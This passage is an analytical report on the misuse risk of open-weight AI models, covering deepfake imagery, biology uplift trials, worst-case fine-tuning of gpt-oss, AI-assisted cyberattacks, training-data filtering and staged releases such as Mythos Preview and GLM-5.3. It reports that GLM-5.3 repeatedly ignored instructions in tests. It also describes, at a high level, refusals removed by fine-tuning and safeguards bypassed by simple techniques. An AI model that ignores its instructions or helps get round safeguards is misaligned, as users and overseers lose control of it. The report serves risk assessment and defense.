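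Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. The table applies them to one threat, sexual images of real people made without their consent, using the group's assessment from early 2024.

| Step | What it asks | Answer for sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Individuals and online groups make images of public figures or people they know |
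| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open-weight models? | People had long used Photoshop, and one bot on Telegram had already made over 100,000 such images of women |
| Existing defenses | What limits the harm now? | Platforms can remove known images, but the older software is everywhere |
| Marginal risk | What do open-weight models add? | Users can adapt a model to one person's likeness, and then people without any skill can use it |
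| Ease of defense | Can society adapt? | Nobody can withdraw models that run on a phone or laptop, but websites can stop distributing the adapted versions |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions might fail? | Future models may have better protections, but people will still have the old ones |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk here and that good defenses would be hard to find. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws. In early 2024 they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models, and they expected defenders to keep better tools than attackers.

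They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Some described a frightening use of a model without comparing it to what people could do before, while others overlooked existing defenses. The danger may still be real, but an incomplete study cannot establish how much of it comes from publishing weights.

The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. The same model might add a lot compared with a search engine, less compared with a hosted model with weak safeguards, and nothing compared with another open-weight model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons can mislead because researchers find it hard to agree on a baseline. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to choose the baseline that makes the added misuse look smallest.

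Even a good estimate of marginal risk does not settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

### Sexual abuse imagery

Later evidence supports the 2024 assessment of sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the versions depicted women. The targets ranged from celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram. Many of the versions had labels or descriptions that made clear they were meant for making sexual images, though a download does not prove that someone made one.

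Offenders also use these models to make sexual abuse images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and has them removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under UK law. The forum's users favored open models, which they could run at home without filters or records.

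Hosted models can cause the same kind of harm when the developer guards them badly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. After a public outcry, xAI restricted Grok's image feature, which Stability AI cannot do for the copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded in 2022.

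This is the clearest case of added harm from published weights. Making the images requires no laboratory or accomplices, and hardly any skill once someone has adapted the model. Someone who downloads the model therefore faces far fewer obstacles to harming a victim than someone trying to use a biological weapon.

### Can a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

Two trials in early 2024, one by the research organization RAND and one by OpenAI, compared people planning a biological attack with and without a language model. Kapoor and colleagues cite both as finding that the models gave no significant advantage over the internet alone. The models were much weaker than today's, and the participants only had to write plans or answer questions.

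*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a later trial of practical work, in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to do laboratory tasks with or without help from AI models. The tasks resembled the steps in building a virus, and both groups could use the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

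The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it. Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a moderate effect.

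Written tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had answered. Together, the two trials suggest that models already supply knowledge well, and that a lack of hands-on lab skill is now the bigger obstacle for beginners.

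Both trials measured how much AI adds to the internet, not how much published weights add to hosted access. In the trial of written tasks, about nine in ten participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the hosted models' safeguards. If hosted models already give such help, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less than the fourfold figure suggests. It would add more if developers tightened the safeguards on hosted models, because people would then have a stronger reason to switch to published weights.

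### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Most developers had estimated the risk of such a release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. That rate is a poor measure of risk once a user can remove the refusals, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model.

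Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical experts and could spend millions of dollars on further training. They used OpenAI's own methods to make versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused anything. They trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking, and did not release either.

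OpenAI's threshold for concern is a rating of "High," which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version of their modified model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged below High. The modified model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

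The hacking version barely improved on the original, and both failed every task on simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of the hard puzzles from hacking competitions. An attacker who searches published code for flaws can make that many attempts, especially on a private copy that nobody monitors. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

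According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach "High" in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing the weights might slightly increase what people could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

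The test was more demanding than a count of refusals, but Wallace and colleagues gave extra training only to gpt-oss, not to the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot models they compared it with. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they also used fairly small sets of training problems and simple tools, so a patient attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

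They also point out a weakness in relying on marginal risk. If every developer compares its model with the best one already published, each release can look harmless while the total danger grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100, the best open-weight model scores 70, and each new release raises the best score by 5%. The eighth release crosses the threshold, even though it improves on the seventh by only 5%. Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider the absolute level of danger as well.

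That warning has become more relevant since 2025. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, might help a moderately funded state program develop weapons of mass destruction. By June 2026 an open-weight model had matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. That doesn't show it matched Opus in biology, but a developer cannot assume that the reassuring results for gpt-oss hold for models this much stronger and would have to repeat the test.

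### Cyberattacks in the fall of 2026

Evidence about hacking has changed faster than evidence about biology. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no one who had successfully used open-weight models to find software flaws for malicious purposes. In 2025, gpt-oss could not get through a simple simulated network. By the fall of 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds working exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview.

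In October, Nathan Lambert argued in the essay *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that people had exaggerated the danger. GLM-5.3's weights had been available for more than a month, and Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed." Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine."

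Events during the rest of the month challenged that argument. Developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began calling the month "Black October." The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers apparently stole billions of dollars. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the essay but admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the costly changes ahead.

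But these events are poor evidence about open-weight models. A disclosure often means a defender found the flaw before an attacker did. Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies had suffered large thefts long before AI could help, and nobody had traced the Binance theft to an open-weight model.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then offered more direct evidence. On 24 November, three of its officials wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let a model plan an attack, carry it out and learn from its failures with little human help. Security teams originally built these programs to test their own systems.

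*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the officials, the frameworks made attacks fast, persistent and cheap when attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Some victims suffered outages, and attackers took over the systems of others. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials said Artex was getting the most attention of the frameworks at the time. Hackers reportedly used it to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups have it.

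That is serious evidence of a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but it supports only a limited claim about published weights. The officials did not say how many attacks there were. They named six frameworks but no models, and did not estimate how many attackers had used open-weight models rather than stolen or resold access to hosted ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, but also fits the spread of a better framework.

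The date of the rise is a little uncertain. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had launched its annual report with a warning about a coming surge in attacks. Martin (2026) wrote then in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers were finding many more flaws but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Victims may have reported the September and October attacks late, or the experts may have been using a different measure.

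The security company CrowdStrike has gone further in linking attacks to open-weight models. Johnson reports that the company is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said that in the right hands even older open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, can become powerful hacking tools because attackers can easily overcome their safeguards. In one case, an attacker picked a healthcare organization in Argentina and told a model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's systems handled database commands. Johnson does not say which model the attacker used.

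To calculate the marginal risk, investigators would also need to know what the attackers would have done without open-weight models. Suppose attackers used open-weight models in 60 of 100 attacks and access bought from resellers in the other 40. If half of the open-weight attacks would have happened anyway with resold access, publication added 30 attacks. Nobody has published figures like these, and they would be hard to collect.

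Public evidence probably also understates how often attackers use open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can check their own records for hackers and report them. When an attacker runs a model privately, the only traces are on the attacker's and victim's machines, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Lambert's search for public evidence would therefore tend to miss these attacks.

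Even so, later events contradict only part of what Lambert wrote. Attacks increased, so the claim that little has changed is no longer true. But Lambert also predicted that a leak of Mythos Preview would speed up attacks rather than create a new kind of danger, and the NCSC found something close to that. Its officials said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks they had seen. Two months of attacks are not enough to show whether that will last.

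### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use open-weight models too. A company can search its own code for flaws without sending it to an AI developer, and a security firm can adapt a model to its own tools. In a forecast of cyber threats through 2027, the NCSC judged that capable open-source models make it easier to build tools for both attack and defense.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can inspect their own source code and monitor their own networks, while attackers usually have to work from outside. Each flaw they fix stays fixed for everyone who installs the patch. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says AI helped the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patch more than a thousand flaws in one month. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that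 does great damage but also clears the dry brush.

But in the short term attackers can move faster. Defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one. Mistakes can also do defenders more harm. An attacker whose model fails at nine of ten attempts loses a few dollars, but one bad change by a defender's model can take a hospital's records offline. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favor attackers for now because autonomous defenses are not mature enough to rely on. Johnson also reports outages in the United States that seem to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws found by AI.

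Saxe accepts that attackers now have good models and concludes that defenders need better ones. He criticizes the restrictions on Mythos for keeping it from defenders, since Anthropic could have monitored how customers used it. This supports wider hosted access rather than publishing the weights. Defenders benefit from having the weights mainly when they must keep their code private, want to adapt the model, or cannot get hosted access.

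In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models, partly on the grounds that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while defense would take years. Even Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, had to develop, test, manufacture and distribute them.

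The difference in speed is real, and open-weight models would do little to reduce it. They might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but they cannot run a clinical trial or build a factory. Nobody can vaccinate a population overnight, the way a software company can patch millions of computers. Amodei's argument still depends on a model that can help a malicious person complete the practical work, and the 2025 laboratory trial found little sign of one. If such a model appears, its benefits to defenders will be a weak reason to publish its weights.

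Amodei runs a company that competes with open-weight developers, so he has an interest in this argument. But he opposes banning open-weight models. He says a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals, and that models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wants governments to require that both open and closed models be tested for biological, hacking and other risks before release, with less capable models exempt.

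### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Monitoring and account bans stop working when a user downloads the weights. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. If the knowledge is not in the weights, a user cannot recover it by removing the model's refusals, and this protection remains in every copy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Before training, they searched the text for terms linked to dangerous biology, used a second program to classify the flagged documents, and removed those it classified as dangerous. The models trained on the filtered text showed much less knowledge of the subject than a model trained on all the text, and performed as well on unrelated tasks.

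The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier protections, which developers had added after the main training, typically failed within a few dozen steps. An attacker can still restore the knowledge to a filtered model, but must collect much more material and pay for much more training.

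OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology. The two results are compatible, because a model may still learn most of the same biology from half of a very large collection of texts. A developer probably has to remove nearly everything on a dangerous topic.

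Even thorough filtering has a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who already has the right papers can give them to a filtered model and ask for help understanding them. Filtering is therefore most useful against novices who don't know what to look for. It is also unclear how well filtering works for much larger models, which may infer some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

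Filtering training data works better against some threats than others. A developer can remove texts about dangerous viruses and still have a good programming model, although virologists would find it less useful. Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because a model that understands code well enough to fix a flaw can usually exploit one too. Developers can also leave sexual material out of an image model's training data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Many users complained and kept using the earlier versions, which they had already downloaded.

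## What did the delays of 2026 achieve?

Because hacking skill is hard to filter out of a programming model, a developer worried about misuse may have little choice but to delay releasing the weights. In 2026, three developers each withheld a new model's weights, for anywhere from a few weeks to indefinitely.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April | July | 14 August |
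| Access at first | About 50 chosen partners | Hosted | Hosted, with some functions for partners only |
| Weights published | No | July | 28 August |
| Stated purpose of the delay | Let defenders fix software first | Apparently none related to safety | Test the model and strengthen safeguards |

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair that software before attackers had an equally good model. In its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model.

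By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Anthropic's report gives a running count of fixes only for open-source software, where the company itself scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview.

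| Stage by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged them | 6,202 |
| Reviewers, mostly outside security firms, checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed them as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers patched them | 75 |

The 530 flaws include 175 that Anthropic passed on to maintainers without review, at their request. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about, and about 1% of those the model had flagged. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to verify that it has reached a real bank.

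Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and most of the reports were recent. But many maintainers are volunteers who already had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

By convention, someone who reports a flaw gives the maintainer about 90 days before publishing it. For a flaw that Anthropic reported on 22 May, that period ended on 20 August, eight days before Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and for any it reported after 30 May, the weights came out before the 90 days were over. Maintainers may have fixed many of these flaws much sooner, but even a delay of almost five months left little time to spare.

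Anthropic accordingly promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. On 2 June it added about 150 organizations to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care in more than 15 countries.

### Did defenders need Mythos Preview?

The 10,000 flaws would measure what Mythos Preview achieved only if older models could not have found them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws from building exploits.

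Mythos Preview was clearly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at building exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test that skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics who argued that the two models were equally good relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

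The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models. With that much free use, defenders might have found many of the same flaws using an older model.

Two examples support this suspicion. The start-up AISLE says small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, had already searched their code with other AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

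Defenders could also do a lot with a public model. By Anthropic's own figures, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were repairing their own code.

Epoch AI did find one practical advantage for defenders. Mythos Preview generally raised fewer false alarms, probably because it could confirm a flaw by building an exploit. That saves reviewers' time, the scarcest resource in the effort.

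Project Glasswing gave defenders a strong model and money, and it kept the model from everyone else. The model and money probably account for most of the 10,000 flaws found, and defenders might have found many of them even if the model had not been withheld from others. Anthropic mainly denied attackers the model's ability to build exploits, where its lead was largest. Withholding the model therefore made sense, but the number of flaws found doesn't measure how much harm the withholding prevented.

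### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through hosted access first and promised the weights by the end of July. It apparently gave no public safety reason for the delay. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who said in August that GLM-5.3 was, as far as they knew, the first case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

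The US and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July. One of their tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to gain up to 16 capabilities, such as reading memory it should not have access to. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code inside the part of the browser that V8 controls.

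*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 21.

Zhipu's page for GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face lists a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. The two results are compatible because Zhipu's figure includes partial credit. It means that Kimi K3 gained about five of the 16 capabilities on a typical task. The zero is more useful for deciding whether to release the weights, since someone who can read a little memory has not yet taken control of anything. But it does not prove that Kimi K3 could never succeed. If each task is one independent trial, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still have about a one-in-20 chance of failing all 41.

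On this evidence, the risk of hacking gave Moonshot little reason to wait longer. The test also shows that two governments can assess a model within weeks of its launch, so even a short period of hosted access is useful if the developer is willing to act on the results. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat, but that reassurance did not last, because Zhipu was already preparing to release a model that scored 54.4%.

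### Zhipu's two weeks

Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and wrote on its Hugging Face page that the model's hacking skill had "developed faster than we expected." The previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. Zhipu said it would use the two weeks before publication to test the model further and strengthen its safeguards.

The delay stopped people from copying the model but not from using it. Anyone could subscribe from $18 a month or pay for requests through the API. KrASIA reports that Zhipu initially limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users, under a program it called "trusted access."

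*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security company Qi An Xin among Zhipu's testers. They reported 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. This looks like a smaller Project Glasswing, but the testers had found nearly all the flaws before the two-week delay began. Axios already reported a total of more than 2,400 when Zhipu announced the model, and attributed it to Zhipu's GLM models in general.

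By 18 August, Zhipu had published details of only 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to noze. Secrecy is normal while developers prepare patches, but it meant that outsiders could check only about 2% of the claim. Ten days later Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anyone could then search for the same flaws with a model like the one that had found them, and attackers could look for any that developers had not yet patched.

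Two weeks was too short for most of that work. If a maintainer learned of a serious flaw on 14 August and took two weeks to fix it, the average Anthropic reports, the patch would have been ready on the day the weights came out. Users would then have had to install it, and Verizon's figures suggest that organizations take about 55 days to patch half of the most urgent flaws.

The delay might still have made the model itself safer. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and users can remove it. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, had warned in July that people running GLM-5.2 themselves could get around its safeguards. Zhipu acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified GLM-5.3.

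Some users noticed a difference and started threads on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page with titles such as "More refusals than 5.2." But they were comparing it with the June model, so Zhipu may have made the change before 14 August. To find out what changed during the two weeks, someone would have to give the same requests to the hosted version from 14 August and the weights from 28 August.

### The tests that came later

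CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after Zhipu released the weights, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. Anthropic's report, by Fasano and colleagues, quotes CAISI's description of GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute took longer, publishing its results on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, which agrees with Zhipu's own figures.

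These findings came too late to affect Zhipu's decision. Zhipu could have given the same institutes early access to the hosted model and waited for their results before setting a date. At CAISI's pace, that would have added about three weeks.

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If both models made 410 attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were also independent, the true difference could plausibly range from six percentage points in Mythos Preview's favor to three in GLM-5.3's.

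GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's figures for a timed test in which models attack known flaws. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Claude Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic describes it as only modestly better at hacking. GLM-5.3 did about half as well as Mythos 5 on Zhipu's six-hour test, but almost 90% as well as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test.

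The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading models did better. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

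Reports that GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 relied on a different benchmark, CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and must write code that triggers a crash. Epoch AI thinks the best models already score about as high as the test allows, so a 0.7-point lead means very little.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

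Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial interest in these conclusions, and it was less than two months from selling shares to the public. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's report with the position of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wants more open American models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since people who download models need chips to run them. Findings from CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute make it hard to dismiss Anthropic's main point, that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable for a model anyone can download, but its near tie with Mythos Preview is less certain.

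### The smaller model that did not wait

While Zhipu was holding back the weights of the full GLM-5.3 for safety testing, it published those of GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence. The smaller model has 320 billion weights instead of 753 billion. People had been using it on several platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it, until Zhipu confirmed its identity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which reported the release, still listed the full model's weights as due later.

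Flash turned out to be capable of serious attacks. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), a French summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic used Flash to build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. By late September, versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards were circulating online.

One successful attack does not show how often Flash succeeds, and the full model may be much better. But an attacker who wanted a cheap tool for private use already had one before 28 August. A developer that delays a model because of a dangerous skill needs to test the smaller models related to it for the same skill, especially if it trained them similarly.

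### How long was the head start?

Project Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April. When their head start ended depends on which ability matters and whether safeguards count.

| What others could use | Date | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, hosted with safeguards | 9 June | 63 |
| GLM-5.2's weights | Mid-June | About 70 |
| GLM-5.3, hosted | 14 August | 129 |
| GLM-5.3's weights | 28 August | 143 |

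For building exploits on a private machine, the head start was 143 days. Zhipu's delay contributed the last 14 days, about a tenth of the total. The organizations that joined on 2 June had 87 days. Everyone else had to rely on public models, including Fable 5. Pixee's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) dates Fable 5 to 9 June. A US government order soon interrupted access to it.

The head start was shorter for finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that in tests by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting certain kinds of flaw, which would reduce the head start to about 70 days. If Epoch AI is right that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, defenders may have had almost no exclusive advantage.

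The lead in building exploits could also have been longer than 143 days. Lee and Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Counted back from 28 August, that gap would make GLM-5.3 comparable to closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. If so, no one could download a model equal to Mythos Preview in August, and the near tie Anthropic found reflects the particular flaws it chose.

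Defenders had less time than Anthropic had led them to expect. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. Just 87 days later, Zhipu published one that came close, at least on Anthropic's own test. An organization that had planned for six months would have been only halfway through its preparations.

An article in Lawfare argued in July that keeping dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on better security. GLM-5.3, a model close to Mythos Preview, did become public quickly, which supports the prediction behind that argument. But better security takes time, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are an example of what defenders can do with a few months.

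### What would have happened without the delays?

Nobody can test what would have happened in 2026 if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. AI-assisted attacks rose in the fall, after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, but it is unclear whether they would have risen sooner or further without Project Glasswing. The months before may have been quiet because attackers lacked a good enough model, or because they needed time to learn how to use the ones they had.

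OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence of what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 launched more widely than Mythos Preview, and no cyber catastrophe followed. But by Epoch AI's measure, GPT-5.5 was well behind the version of Mythos Preview that partners received, and OpenAI kept GPT-5.5's weights private.

Researchers could compare software that had early access to Mythos Preview with similar software that did not. If the delay helped, attackers should have exploited fewer new flaws in the partners' products after August, relative to those products' earlier record. The comparison would be somewhat unfair because Anthropic chose partners whose failure could affect huge numbers of people, and such partners are also attractive targets. Comparing the April partners with those that joined in June would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the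 second group came from different industries.

Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, researchers could test this more directly by running the model on the version of Firefox from before Mozilla's repairs and counting how many of the 271 flaws it finds and can exploit. If it could exploit 40, Mozilla had fixed 40 flaws that the model could exploit before attackers could download it. If it could exploit none, the repairs did little to protect Firefox users from GLM-5.3, though they may still matter against a stronger model. The researchers would need to make sure that GLM-5.3 had not learned about the flaws from Mozilla's published patches. They could run a similar test on the open-source projects and also check which patches had reached users by 28 August.

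## Who gains and who loses when access is staged?

In April 2026, Anthropic chose about 50 partners to receive access to Claude Mythos Preview and made every other company, university and government wait. Critics of staged access object to a company making such choices as much as to the choices themselves.

### The argument from power

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work with the best models and what research those people may do. Konwinski accepts that misuse is a serious danger, but thinks that people who worry about misuse don't often enough treat concentrated control as a danger of its own. He compares AI to railroads, oil and electricity, on which the rest of the economy depends.

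A software company with early access can improve its products before competitors without it can start. The developer's permissions may also determine which questions researchers can study. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, also expect developers to favor outside partners who suit their commercial interests.

Elizabeth Seger, who led that report at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, takes the argument from power seriously but doubts that publishing weights solves the problem. She and her co-authors see good reasons to spread influence more widely, because AI companies are unelected and mainly serve themselves and their shareholders. People who download a model can adapt it to their own needs, but few of them can afford to train the next one. The original developer may also gain influence, because it can build outsiders' improvements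 into its products and hire people who already know its tools.

Seger distinguishes four things people call "democratizing" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and giving the people it affects a say in decisions about it. She told the podcast AXRP (2023) that wider access is neither good nor bad in itself, and that a democratic process might conclude that most people should not have a very dangerous technology. She thinks a public panel for every release would cost too much, but that the public could help decide how much risk is acceptable.

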